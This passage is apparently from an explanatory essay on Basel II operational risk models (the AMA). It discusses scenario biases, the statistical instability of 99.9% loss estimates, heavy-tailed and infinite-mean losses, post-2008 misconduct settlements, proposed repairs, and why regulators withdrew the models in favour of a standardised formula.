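Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a figure they have already seen. If the evidence for a workshop includes a €50 million loss at another bank, managers may start from that figure and adjust too little. The Basel Committee warned that this makes the range of estimates too narrow and understates extreme losses. Availability bias makes easily remembered events seem more likely, so managers meeting just after a well-known trading scandal may overestimate the likelihood of rogue trading. Overconfidence can lead managers to underestimate a risk because they have seen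 few losses from it. The format of the question also affects the estimates, since people asked to divide probability among several ranges tend to give each a similar share.

Managers could also have a motive to keep estimates low, because a higher figure could require more capital for their part of the bank. Shevchenko and Wüthrich considered scenario analysis useful partly because it could give business units an incentive to manage risk better. But a unit that benefits from a lower estimate can get one either by reducing the risk or by arguing for a lower number.

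Of the 42 banks in the survey, only 17 took explicit precautions against overconfidence, 14 against motivational bias, 13 against availability bias and 11 against anchoring. Nobody measured how far these biases had distorted the estimates.

The Basel Committee's data exercise found that, at AMA banks, scenarios and actual losses implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses. This is indirect evidence that the scenarios were realistic, but it is weaker because most participants could consult those losses when they developed the scenarios.

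For rarer losses, the estimates look surprisingly thin-tailed. The typical bank's scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The second figure is only 2.2 times the first. With a Pareto tail of ξ = 1, it would be ten times the first, and Moscadelli's estimates of ξ from actual losses were above 1 for some business lines. The comparison is rough, since the Committee's figures are medians across whole banks and Moscadelli studied separate business lines. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would the habit of giving each scenario a single cost, which rules out any loss larger than the costliest scenario.

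### The 2011 guidelines

The Committee published its final guidelines in June 2011 as the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2011). The Basel Committee's draft of the previous December lists nine things that supervisors would expect to find in an established scenario process:

- a clearly defined process that the bank can repeat
- good background preparation for participants
- qualified facilitators who run the sessions consistently
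- participants from the business and the risk function, along with specialists in the subject
- a structured way of selecting the data behind the estimates
- thorough records of the reasoning and evidence
- independent challenge, with oversight by the central risk function
- a process that responds to changes inside and outside the bank
- ways of reducing biases, including anchoring, availability and motives

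The draft also acknowledged that scenario estimates are inherently subjective and very uncertain. It called for the model to reflect this in a range of capital figures, which would help the bank and its supervisor decide how cautious the final figure should be.

These safeguards could make estimates more consistent and easier to question, but it was much harder to show that the estimates were accurate. Basel II required banks to compare scenarios with their losses over time, but this provides little feedback on estimates of rare events. If managers estimate that an event happens once in 100 years and they are right, there is a 95% chance that it won't happen in the next five. If the true rate is four times as high, the chance is still 82%, so five years without the event would barely help a bank tell which rate is correct.

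### The case for scenarios

Defenders of scenario analysis argued that it was the only forward-looking part of the model. The business environment and control factors were also forward-looking, but only ten banks reported that these contributed directly to capital, with a median share of 11%. In practice, a new product or a new type of cyberattack could affect the capital figure mainly through scenarios. Speakers at an industry conference in London warned that a model without scenarios could miss important events (Risk.net, *Scenarios fill the speculative gaps, op risk panel says*). Peters and colleagues later objected that the 2016 replacement formula would discard key sources of data.

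The other defence is that the discussion was valuable even if the number was poor. A manager who has to explain how a payment failure could cost €50 million may discover that the backup system has never been tested, and the bank can then fix this. The Basel Committee agreed that well-run workshops were an effective way to get managers to identify their main risks. This was the judgement of supervisors who had seen the process, but they offered no comparison of later losses at banks with and without good workshops.

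Capital rules also gave banks a reason to take scenario analysis seriously. Baruh says that scenarios were accepted to some extent while regulators required them, and that some managers now doubt whether the results are robust enough for critical decisions. Banks still use scenarios to assess their own risks, but *Op risk capital*, a Risk.net editorial, reports that many of the specialists who worked on them moved on once the AMA was due to be withdrawn.

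## Could the models estimate a loss expected once in a thousand years?

In the running example, a cell with ten losses a year needs about €2.1 billion of capital, and nearly all of that comes from the loss size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Ten years of records contain about 100 losses, the largest of which is typically around €165 million, so the modeller has to estimate a loss 12 times as large as any in the data.

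*Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* calculates that, without fitting a curve, a bank with this cell would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records, to estimate the 99.9% value-at-risk directly from its own data to within 10%. If the modeller fits a curve and knows for certain that severity is lognormal, about 12,700 losses are enough, but collecting them still takes more than 1,200 years.

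### Small errors in σ

The one-in-10,000 loss is e^(μ + 3.719σ), so raising σ by 0.2 roughly doubles it. The cell needs about €1.0 billion of capital if σ is 1.8 and €4.4 billion if σ is 2.2.

A modeller with 100 losses can't reliably tell these values apart. In a lognormal fit to n losses, the standard error of σ is about σ/√(2n), which here is 2/√200, or 0.14. The 95% range for σ is therefore about 1.72 to 2.28, which gives capital of €0.8 billion to €5.9 billion. Including uncertainty about μ widens the capital range only slightly, to roughly €0.7 billion to €6.3 billion.

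The problem is worse when the tail is heavier. *Standardized Measurement Approach for Operational risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes a large bank with 990 small losses a year and ten large ones drawn from a lognormal distribution with μ = 14. When σ rises from 2.5 to 2.8, the bank's average yearly loss rises 43%, from €769 million to €1.1 billion, but its 99.9% value-at-risk almost triples, from €14.6 billion to €42.0 billion. With ten years of large losses, the standard error of σ would be about 0.18, so the bank could easily mistake one of these values of σ for the other.

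Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, studied the same kind of error with loss data from the ORX consortium. He treated a fitted curve as the truth, drew small artificial samples from it, refitted the curve to each sample and calculated value-at-risk each time. For most curves, the fitted parameters scattered around the true ones much as statistical theory predicts, even in small samples. But the number of losses needed for a stable value-at-risk varied greatly between curves, and the flexibility of a four-parameter curve made its results very unstable. Larsen, who worked at Deutsche Bank, also noted that some national supervisors had begun to ask for a separate model of each legal entity, which split the few large losses into even smaller groups.

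A single new loss can change the capital figure substantially. Suppose the bank's 100 losses give exactly μ = 14 and σ = 2, and the bank then loses €2 billion in a single event. Refitting the curve raises σ to 2.12 and capital from €2.1 billion to about €3.6 billion. The bank may be no riskier than before, since the original curve already allowed for such a loss.

Small losses can also raise the capital requirement, which Larsen mentions as a further test of stability. If the new loss is only €10,000, the size of a minor processing error, capital still rises by more than €250 million, to about €2.4 billion. A lognormal curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it can fit an unusually small loss only by spreading out towards larger losses as well as smaller ones.

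### Curves that agree on the data

So far the example has assumed that the modeller knows the curve is lognormal. In practice, the lognormal was one of several curves a modeller could choose. The next table compares the example's lognormal curve with a Pareto tail that matches it exactly at two points, the amounts that one loss in ten and one loss in 100 exceed.

| Share of losses that are larger | Lognormal (€ million) | Pareto tail (€ million) |
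|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 126 | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 581 | 1,019 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,044 | 8,237 |

Over ten years, the bank would expect ten losses above €16 million and one above €126 million. No statistical test could distinguish the two curves from so few losses, yet one requires about four times as much capital as the other.

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, found the same thing in real data. They took seven US banks, each with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more, fitted a range of severity curves and simulated a million years with each. Thin-tailed curves such as the exponential and the gamma failed tests of fit. Several heavier-tailed curves passed at most of the banks but often gave implausible capital estimates. With a Pareto tail fitted to the largest 5% of losses, the capital estimate exceeded the bank's total assets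 at three of the seven. The median estimate was 0.79% of assets with the g-and-h distribution, and 0.27% when they drew from the recorded losses instead of fitting a curve. Drawing from recorded losses probably underestimates capital, because no simulated loss can be larger than the largest on record.

The tests of fit didn't help choose a threshold for the Pareto tail either. Dutta and Perry tried thresholds that left between ten and 1,000 losses in the tail. Almost all the thresholds passed, although capital was highly sensitive to the choice.

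"A Tale of Tails" recommended the g-and-h distribution because it fitted well and gave realistic capital estimates at all seven banks. The paper counted any estimate below 3% of a bank's assets as realistic, and acknowledged that this limit was arbitrary. The check makes sense, because some other distributions gave estimates larger than the bank's total assets. But it means that the modeller's prior opinion about the right amount of capital influences which model is chosen to calculate it.

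Even a bank that sticks to one family of curves may face this ambiguity. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes one cell at a US bank that used the AMA. The modeller was looking for the pair of μ and σ that made the recorded losses most probable, which the paper compares to climbing a hill. This hill had a long, flat ridge instead of a peak, because a lower μ with a higher σ fitted the losses about as well as a higher μ with a lower σ. Points on the ridge gave capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion, and the bank had no statistical reason to prefer any of them.

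Ames and colleagues describe such cases as all too common. They had an interest in the outcome, since Scott took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street. Of the eight US banks they compared, State Street had the largest share of operational risk in its risk-weighted assets, at 32%. Still, their example is consistent with the standard errors above.

The best-fitting family may also change as new losses arrive. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* identifies this as a cause of unstable capital from year to year. As a remedy, it proposes choosing curves partly by how well they estimate quantiles of yearly losses and partly by how many unrecorded small losses they imply.

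### Losses with an infinite mean

Some operational losses may have tails so heavy that their mean is infinite. Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. Chen and Wang's *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that his estimates of the tail parameter α were below 1 in six of the eight business lines, which implies an infinite mean. In two of those six, α was significantly below 1 at the 95% level. Chen and Wang also cite studies of cyber losses that put α at 0.6 to 0.7.

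No bank can lose an infinite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this, but point out that an infinite-mean curve may still fit the recorded losses best, and that modellers who cap the losses or thin the tail may get varying or misleading results. Value-at-risk itself stays finite. It just becomes extremely sensitive to the tail. For a pure Pareto tail, Dutta and Perry give the formula

capital = τ × (1000 × N)^ξ,

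where N is the number of losses a year above the threshold τ, and ξ is 1/α. For a bank with ten losses a year above €1 million, this gives:

| ξ | Capital |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | €100 million |
| 0.75 | €1 billion |
| 1 | €10 billion |
| 1.25 | €100 billion |

An infinite mean also undermines diversification, which is why the two cells with α = 0.8 in the earlier example had a combined value-at-risk above the sum of their separate figures. If two independent cells have the same Pareto tail, the chance that at least one of them has a disastrous loss is about twice the chance for either alone. To keep the bank's overall probability at one in 1,000, the modeller must therefore find the loss that each cell exceeds only once in 2,000 years. Diversification reduces the combined figure below the sum of the separate ones only if that loss is less than twice the once-in-1,000-years loss. In the lognormal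 example, doubling the number of losses from five to ten a year multiplied value-at-risk by only 1.45. With a Pareto tail the factor is 2^(1/α), which is exactly 2 when α = 1 and more than 2 when α is below 1.

*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to these problems. Switching to another distribution doesn't necessarily avoid them. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) showed that for the g-and-h distribution with realistic parameters, the value-at-risk of the total loss can also exceed the sum of the separate values-at-risk at high quantiles.

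It is unclear how often the mean really is infinite. Dutta and Perry got an infinite mean for the tail at over half of their banks, whatever threshold they chose. They discuss two possible explanations. The data may be contaminated, meaning that the modeller has combined losses that don't come from a single stable process. Pareto fits can also overestimate ξ, even in fairly large samples. They cite simulations by Mignola and Ugoccioni in which this happened with data from lognormal curves, which always have a finite mean.

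In the comparison above, the lognormal curve looks like a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.91 between the one-in-ten loss and the one-in-100 loss. If σ were above about 2.2 instead of 2, the matching ξ would be above 1, and a modeller who relied on losses in that range would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite. The bank would need far more data on extreme losses to discover the mistake.

### Why nobody could check the answer

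Supervisors can check a market risk model by comparing its daily 99% value-at-risk with the actual daily losses. In a year of about 250 trading days, losses should exceed the figure two or three times. If they exceed it ten times, the model is probably wrong.

An estimate of yearly losses can only be checked once a year, and at the 99.9% level even a poor model will usually pass. The table gives the chance that a bank's losses never exceed its value-at-risk.

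| True yearly probability of a larger loss | None in 10 years | None in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the model is right) | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 8% |

If a model understates the probability of such a loss by a factor of 50, its first ten years will probably pass without a loss that contradicts it. The modeller can test the lower part of the curve against ordinary losses, but two curves that agree there can still imply amounts of capital that differ by a factor of four.

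Supervisors could, in principle, test many banks together. If each of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey had ten years of results, there would be 420 yearly tests. Correct models would produce 0.42 exceedances on average, and models that understate the probability tenfold would produce 4.2. Three or more would be strong evidence against the models as a group. But the test wouldn't show which banks had bad models, and it assumes that extreme losses at different banks are independent.

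People who worked closely with the data came to doubt the standard itself. Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009) whether banks could meet the standard with the internal and external data then available. They judged many of the measurement and validation problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. Mignola later chaired the ORX consortium. According to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*, he told a conference in London that the thousand-year standard was fundamentally flawed and misleading, because one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data.

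### The settlements after 2008

These calculations all assume that future losses will come from the same process as past ones. The legal aftermath of the financial crisis showed that this assumption could fail badly.

Misconduct was already the costliest kind of operational loss before the crisis. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* reproduces data that 23 US banks supplied in 2004, in which the category "clients, products and business practices" made up 9% of losses by number and 80% by value. Operational losses of every kind cost those banks about $8.6 billion a year, whereas Ames and colleagues report that fines and penalties from US regulators alone cost financial institutions $31.3 billion in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. The comparison is rough because the two sets of firms differ, but nobody could have predicted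 such years from the earlier records.

The new losses also arrived in clusters. Poor checks on mortgage borrowers, a widespread practice before the crisis, led to large numbers of legal claims. Five mortgage servicers, including Bank of America and JPMorgan, reached a joint $25 billion settlement with US states. The usual model assumes that losses are independent, but here one cause produced many losses in the same period, many of them unusually large. Ames and colleagues point out that US supervisors questioned the assumption themselves. In the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, they asked banks to model how operational losses depend on economic conditions such as unemployment and stock market volatility.

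Once the settlements were in the records, they could instead make estimates too high. After a large loss, banks usually try to fix whatever allowed it, and other banks often do the same. Refitting the model still raises the capital figure, because the data now include a new largest loss and little or no information about the improvement. According to Ames and colleagues, capital therefore moved "always up".

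Because banks shared loss data, one bank's losses could affect another's capital figure. Regulators fined several banks for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and by early 2015 the penalties totalled $5.8 billion. These fines could drive the capital figure of a bank that had never helped to set the rate. ORX removed the names and descriptions of losses to protect its members, so such a bank saw only a very large loss with a region, a business line and an event type, and could hardly prove to its supervisor that the loss was irrelevant.

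Modellers had no good way to treat the settlements. Keeping them in the data meant assuming that similar losses could recur at the same rate, but leaving them out discarded the best evidence of how large a misconduct loss could be. The right choice depended on what banks and regulators would do in future, which modellers could not learn from records of past losses.

### Proposed repairs

Statisticians and banks suggested many ways to make the estimates more stable. The simplest was a better estimator. Opdyke's *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) argues that standard capital estimates vary enormously from sample to sample and perform badly when losses aren't independent or don't all follow the same curve.

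The capital figure is also too high on average, even when the estimate of σ is right on average. In the running example, suppose the estimate of σ is equally likely to be 1.8 or 2.2. The average capital figure is then about €2.7 billion, or 28% too high, because overestimating σ adds much more than underestimating it takes away. A better estimator can remove much of this bias and limit the influence of odd data points, but it can't do much about the shortage of data. With 100 independent losses from a lognormal curve, no unbiased estimator of σ can have a standard error below about 0.14, the figure used to calculate the range from €0.8 billion to €5.9 billion.

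Robust methods have a further drawback in operational risk. They reduce the influence of extreme observations, which, as Ames and colleagues note, may be the most informative losses a bank has. In many other fields, an outlier is probably a mistake, and removing it improves the estimate.

Another approach is to include the uncertainty in the capital figure. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the modeller averages over all plausible parameter values, weighted by their probability, and takes the 99.9% quantile of the resulting distribution of yearly losses. If the modeller starts with no opinion about μ and σ, this raises the example's one-in-10,000 loss from €2.0 billion to about €2.8 billion. The second is to use a cautious upper limit for value-at-risk, such as the level it has a 95% chance of being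 below. This gives about €5 billion, counting only the uncertainty about σ. Both methods reflect the bank's uncertainty better, but they require a bank with few records to hold more capital than an otherwise identical bank with many, and they don't allow for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.

Regulators could also have drawn on the whole industry's data. Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators set the shape of the severity curve for each event type, and that each bank estimate only the scale and frequency from its own losses. If a regulator fixes σ at 2 in the example, the remaining uncertainty about μ gives a range of about €1.4 billion to €3.2 billion, much narrower than before. But if the regulator picks the wrong σ, every bank's capital is wrong in the same direction.

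The pooled data were also less plentiful than they seemed. ORX had about 350,000 losses from 65 firms in 20 countries in early 2015, but these were spread across every event type and business line. Peters and colleagues, criticising a related Basel proposal, doubted that banks that differ in size, country and practices share a loss distribution. US evidence supports them on size. In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020) found that the largest of the big US banking groups had higher operational losses per dollar of assets than the others, mostly because they failed in their obligations to clients or designed faulty products. Scaling up smaller banks' losses in proportion to assets would therefore tend to underestimate the risk at the largest ones.

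Ames and colleagues also proposed that banks estimate a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and multiply it by a number that regulators choose. Market risk rules already worked this way, with a 99% figure and a multiplier of three to four. In the example, the single-loss approximation gives a 95% value-at-risk of about €0.3 billion, although the approximation is rougher at this level. This figure is more stable than the 99.9% figure, since raising σ from 1.8 to 2.2 multiplies it by 2.6 rather than 4.3. It is also easier to check, because losses should exceed it once every 20 years. But the multiplier needed to reach the 99.9% level also depends on σ, and rises from under 6 to over 9 across the same range. A fixed multiplier would make capital steadier because regulators would decide how much to allow for the far tail, instead of banks estimating it.

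Their last statistical suggestion was to average several models, so that no single model determined the result. Averaging reduces the jump in the estimate when one model changes. But when the models disagree by a large factor, the highest figure dominates a simple average. The lognormal and Pareto figures in the first table average €5.1 billion, and the Pareto figure accounts for 80% of that.

Some evidence suggests that critics overstated the instability, at least for banks with many losses. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) simulated ten years of losses 100 times for each of 134 realistic combinations of frequency and severity. Each time, they refitted a lognormal curve and compared the resulting capital with the formula that the Basel Committee had proposed in March 2016. The model's figures generally varied less than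 the formula's. All three worked for banks, but they had also worked on the 2009 paper that called many of the measurement problems insurmountable, so they were not defending the 99.9% standard out of habit. Their simulated banks had between 100 and 10,000 losses a year, which makes σ much easier to estimate than with ten. The losses were also independent and came from a lognormal curve, so the modeller could not choose the wrong family, and the simulation left out disruptions such as a wave of lawsuits.

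## Why did regulators withdraw the models instead of repairing them?

In November 2014 a repair still seemed likely. The Basel Committee's *Reducing excessive variability in banks' regulatory capital ratios* (2014), a report to G20 leaders, set out a plan to give banks fewer modelling choices for credit, market and operational risk. Regulators also suggested changes to the AMA, such as a confidence level below 99.9% and better use of scenarios. About a year later Bill Coen, the Committee's secretary general, told Risk.net that the AMA had "not worked as intended" and that he expected the Committee to propose removing it. According to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, this surprised specialists and people close to the Committee, who had thought removal the less likely outcome.

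### The official reasons and their evidence

In its March 2016 consultation, the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models because they were complex and banks built them so differently that the results were hard to compare. This made risk-weighted assets more variable and weakened confidence in capital ratios. *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management* (Schwartz, 2016) reports another reason, that the existing rules had left some banks with too little capital.

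An investor comparing two banks' capital ratios can't tell how much of the difference comes from the banks' operational risk models. Because the minimum ratio is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the rules multiply a bank's operational risk figure by 12.5 and add the result to its other risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has €40 billion of capital and €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, €100 billion of which come from an operational risk figure of €8 billion. Its capital ratio is 10%. If a new model halves the operational risk figure, risk-weighted assets fall to €350 billion and the ratio rises to 11.4%, although the bank is no safer than before.

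The Basel Committee had good evidence that banks used different methods, because its survey of 42 banks had found different loss thresholds, numbers of cells, severity curves and weights for scenarios. But it also had to show that banks with similar risks arrived at different figures, and it published little on this for operational risk. The Committee's *Reports on measures to reduce risk-weighted asset variability* (2014) refers to studies that found material differences in capital ratios unrelated to the riskiness of banks' portfolios, but those studies looked at how banks weighted their assets. Supervisors can compare how ten banks rate the same loan, but they can't easily do the same for fraud, because the risk depends on each bank's staff and controls.

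Ames and colleagues report that operational risk's share in the disclosures of non-US banks grew from about 9% in 2008 to 13% in 2012, and that US banks were far above the range elsewhere. They attribute the gap mainly to the much greater legal liability that banks face in the United States. If they are right, much of the variation between banks reflected real differences in risk. GlobalCapital's opinion column *Just scrap operational risk* even argues that most banks' figures were quite close together, because everyone was guessing under the same rules, but were far too low for the losses that followed.

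The Committee could cite the long list of choices a modeller had to make as evidence that the models were complex. It also mentioned a review of the AMA's costs and benefits, but Credit Suisse complained in its May 2016 comments to the Committee that the consultation included no supporting evidence, unlike the 2014 proposal for the simpler methods. The bank also noted that none of the consultation's three questions was about whether to withdraw the models.

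The evidence on lost confidence mostly concerned risks other than operational risk. The Basel Committee dates the loss of faith in capital ratios to the peak of the financial crisis, when the AMA had been available for only about a year and operational risk was a small part of most banks' capital requirements. The AMA can't have done much to cause that loss, though it may have made confidence harder to restore.

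The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) states that capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses, and includes a chart of misconduct fines at 111 banks. The chart doesn't compare the fines with each bank's capital or separate AMA banks from the rest. In 2014 the Committee had said more specifically, in a passage Peters and colleagues quote, that losses had grown during and after the crisis while requirements under the simpler methods had stayed level or even fallen. This is evidence against those methods, which based requirements on income. In the United States, where large banks had to use the AMA, requirements had become very large. The published evidence of a shortfall was therefore weaker for the AMA than for the methods it was meant to improve on. The 2017 summary had better support for its additional claim that internal models could hardly predict misconduct fines,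 as the settlements after 2008 had shown.

### What a bank gained from a lower figure

The 2017 summary gives another reason, which is that a bank has an incentive to produce low figures when those figures determine its minimum capital. This applies to all of banks' own models. A lower requirement lets a bank lend more with the same shareholders' funds or pay more out to shareholders.

A bank could get a low capital figure without falsifying anything, by choosing among defensible models. The two severity curves in the previous section fitted the same losses, yet one implied four times as much capital as the other, and a modeller could have defended either. Suppose a bank tries five reasonable models, each with an even chance of giving too low a figure, and uses the lowest result. If the models' errors are independent, that result has a 31/32 chance (97%) of being too low. Models fitted to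 the same losses tend to err in the same direction, so the real effect would be smaller, but choosing the lowest result biases the figure downward even if each model is unbiased.

The bank also knew more than its supervisor about which models it had rejected, and its managers knew where its controls were weak. Sometimes it had a good reason to withhold this knowledge. Migueis (2018), in *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?*, points out that banks worried about revealing how much they expected to lose in legal cases. If a bank's model includes a €500 million settlement and the figure becomes public, the other side has little reason to accept €300 million.

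Market risk rules contain a partial remedy. If a bank's losses exceed its 99% value-at-risk unusually often, the supervisor raises the multiplier that converts the estimate into capital, so a bank that underestimates its risk may soon have to hold more capital. This gives banks some automatic incentive to be accurate, although Migueis, a Federal Reserve economist, argues in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework* (2017) that the penalty is too weak on its own. The AMA had no equivalent, because losses almost never exceed a 99.9% estimate.

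Direct evidence that banks manipulated their operational risk models is scarce, so Migueis relies on studies of credit risk. One found that banks' own models systematically underestimated how many borrowers would default. Another found that banks with little capital estimated lower default probabilities than well-capitalised ones. A third found that, in countries with weak supervision, the risk-weighted assets of weakly capitalised banks fell sharply after regulators approved their models. Migueis applies the conclusion to operational risk by analogy, which is reasonable because the incentive was the same and the estimates were harder to check. Peters and colleagues, who wanted to keep the AMA, also accept that there is a significant chance of banks misusing complex models to reduce their capital.

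Migueis's own repair would have changed the incentive. Each bank would report its 95% value-at-risk and hold twice that amount in capital. If its losses in a year exceeded the reported figure, it would have to hold an extra $40 the next year for every dollar of excess. Reporting $1 more would cost the bank $2 of capital for certain, but save it $40 in any year when losses exceeded its estimate. The expected saving equals the cost when the chance of such a year is 2/40, or 5%, so the bank does best by reporting its true 95% value-at-risk.

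Migueis tests this on a bank with average losses of $0.8 billion a year. The bank holds $5.0 billion of capital after an ordinary year and $8.3 billion on average, but in one year out of 100 it needs more than $103 billion. Limits on the penalty reduce the $103 billion to about $26 billion. Migueis acknowledges that banks might not believe regulators would enforce very large penalties. A bank nearly ruined by a huge loss could hardly raise the money anyway. At the 99.9% level, the same arithmetic would require a penalty of $2,000 for each dollar of excess loss, so the method can't support the AMA's standard.

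### Benchmarks, floors and add-ons

Supervisors couldn't test the models directly, so they looked for other ways to judge and limit the results. One was to compare a bank's figure with simpler measures, such as its average yearly losses or the capital of similar banks. *Benchmarking Operational Risk Models* (Curti, Ergen and colleagues, 2016) describes benchmarks that US regulators used to decide whether AMA capital was reasonable, and warns that any single benchmark can mislead. A benchmark can identify an unusual figure, but the supervisor still has to work out whether the bank's model or its business is unusual.

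US regulators also limited how far banks could use the models' other inputs to lower estimates based on their own losses. Their 2011 guidance recommended that banks not use scenarios to lower an estimate based on loss data, and that adjustments for control factors stay small. Guidance in 2014 added scrutiny when a bank used other firms' losses to lower its estimate. According to Migueis, the combined guidance made the estimate modeled from a bank's own past losses a floor, so the other three inputs could raise capital but hardly reduce it.

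The 2014 guidance also made it hard for banks to remove large losses from the severity data, even after selling the business responsible. Suppose a bank pays $5 billion over bad mortgages, leaves that market and deletes the loss. A few years later it pays $3 billion for rigging a benchmark, closes that desk and deletes that loss too. Each deletion looks justified, but the bank has a large loss every few years and its model never includes one. Migueis describes this as a systematic underestimate, because a bank can delete old losses at once, while its new businesses may take years to produce any.

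Ames and colleagues argue that US rules tied capital more rigidly to a model for operational risk than for any other risk, so banks got no reduction in capital for better controls. They wanted scenarios and control factors to be able to raise or lower capital. But banks could influence those inputs most easily, and Migueis expected looser rules to bring more gaming and less comparable figures. The US floor protected the capital requirement against optimistic judgements, but it gave up much of the flexibility that had been the reason for the AMA.

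Banks in several other countries often relied mainly on scenarios. If a model of past losses gave €3 billion and one that included scenarios gave €2 billion, a US supervisor would probably have insisted on the higher figure, while a European one might have accepted the lower. By June 2017 the AMA accounted for 29% of risk-weighted assets at the eleven large US banks that used it.

A supervisor who distrusted a bank's figure could also raise the bank's capital requirement under Pillar 2. This could correct a figure that was clearly too low, but the size of the increase depended on the supervisor's judgement. Supervisors also lacked the same data as banks. Heltman's *Fed Still Struggling to Quantify Banks' Risk* reports that David Lynch, a senior Federal Reserve official, told a conference that the central bank lacked agreed methods for counting some rare or unpredictable incidents and estimating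 their cost. Better supervisors could have found careless work and unjustified assumptions, but they could not have discovered the correct 99.9% figure.

### The case for repair

Critics of the withdrawal argued that regulators had helped to create the problem. When supervisors designed the AMA in 2001, they let banks choose among competing modelling methods because prescribing one would have meant deciding which was best, according to Risk.net's *Adios AMA*. National supervisors then developed their own preferences among the methods.

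In its June 2016 response to the Basel Committee, the British Bankers' Association accepted that the models' results might vary too much for regulators and markets to understand. But it blamed this partly on the lack of consensus among regulators, and hoped the Committee would one day reconsider. In *Can the AMA be reborn?*, Hinchliffe suggested that regulators could rescue the models by using them under Pillar 2. He had managed the introduction of Basel II for wholesale firms at the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank supervisor, and he held both banks and regulators responsible for the AMA's failure.

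The differences between regions support this criticism. But they also make a repair look harder, because supervisors who had disagreed for a decade would have had to agree on a common model and enforce it the same way.

Peters and colleagues proposed such a model. Every bank would use the 56 cells of Basel II, with a Poisson distribution for frequency and the generalised gamma, a flexible family of curves that includes the lognormal, for severity. A regression would link frequency and severity to measured control factors, so a bank with fewer failed payments, for example, could get a lower estimate. Regulators would also standardise the method of fitting the curves. Differences between banks' estimates would then come mainly from their data instead of their modellers' preferences.

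This would have made the methods much more comparable, but it would not have solved the shortage of large losses. A bank with 100 large losses in ten years would have fewer than two per cell on average across 56 cells, and the regression adds more quantities to estimate. The bank would still have to supplement its records with scenarios or external losses, which would bring back many of the judgements that standardisation was supposed to remove. Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators set the shape of the severity curve, which deals with the tail more directly by taking the most important estimate away from the bank.

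Credit Suisse, which had used an approved model since 2007, thought it was too soon to abandon what it called an experiment. It wanted the Committee to use a revised standard formula as a benchmark for the models, and until late 2014 it believed the Committee planned to do so. The bank conceded that the 99.9% standard had always been too ambitious for the available data. Its main defence of the AMA was that the model gave managers credit for better controls, which helped persuade them to take operational risk seriously, and that a requirement based on past losses would remove that incentive.

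Two industry associations, the Institute of International Finance and the Global Financial Markets Association, made a similar point in their June 2016 letter to the Basel Committee. They argued that banks had invested heavily in models that reflected changes in their business, which the proposed formula would ignore. The associations also had a financial reason to object. They cited a survey by the ORX consortium in which the formula would have raised the capital requirement at 75% of participating banks, with a median increase of 33% across the sample. Their argument may still be right, but it is hard to separate support for the models from opposition to higher capital. Other practitioners were blunter. The Risk.net article *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the Committee's proposal a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support.

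### Why credit risk models survived

The evidence of gaming was stronger for credit risk models than for the AMA, yet the Committee kept most of them. Incentives alone therefore can't explain why it withdrew the AMA.

One difference is the amount of data. If a bank has 100,000 mortgages and 1% of them default each year, it sees about 1,000 defaults annually. If defaults were independent, one year would be enough to estimate the default rate to within about 6% of its true value. In fact, defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank needs records from good and bad years, but it can still compare its estimates with the outcomes for many borrowers. In the running example of operational risk, ten years of losses narrowed the capital estimate only to between €0.8 billion and €5.9 billion.

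The two kinds of model also estimated different things. A credit risk model estimates inputs, such as the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and the Committee's formula converts them into capital for an extreme year. A bank using the AMA had to estimate its losses in an extreme year with its own model. Under the credit rules, regulators therefore already decided how to model extreme losses, much as Ames and colleagues proposed for operational risk.

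In 2017 the Committee also restricted credit models in areas where defaults are rare:

| Type of risk | Use of banks' own models after the 2017 reforms |
|---|---|
| Retail loans and loans to smaller companies | Still allowed, with minimum values for some inputs |
| Loans to banks and to companies in groups with revenues above €500 million | Allowed only in a version where banks estimate fewer inputs |
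| Shareholdings | Not allowed |
| Operational risk | Not allowed |

In its summary, the Committee explains that banks can't reliably model assets with few defaults. Withdrawing the AMA is consistent with this principle, because extreme operational losses are even rarer than defaults by large companies and have no natural upper limit like the size of a loan.

The Committee introduced an output floor for the remaining models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised methods would give. If those methods give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The original timetable raised the floor in steps, from 50% in 2022 to 72.5% in 2027.

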